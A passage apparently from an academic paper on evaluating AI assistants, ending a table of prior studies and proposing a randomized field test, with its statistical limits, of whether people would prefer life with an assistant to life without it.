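| Williams and colleagues | A model before and after training | Simulated users' ratings |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Replies under different profiles and scoring rules | An automated grader's verdict on each reply |

None of these studies measured whether all of a person's selves would prefer having the system to not having it. Even the control group in the field experiment used a chatbot throughout.

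A direct test would randomly assign people to use the assistant or go without it. Over several months, and in different moods, both groups would judge detailed accounts of life with the assistant and life without it. People would therefore judge the life they had not lived as well as their own, even after the assistant had changed some of them. This would supply some of the judgments that ordinary feedback leaves out, although people may be poor judges of a life they have only read about.

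Such a test could show that an assistant lacks UD, since one person's settled objection would be enough, but not that it has UD. Even if none of 404 participants objected, up to 0.7% of the wider population could still object, at the usual 95% confidence level.
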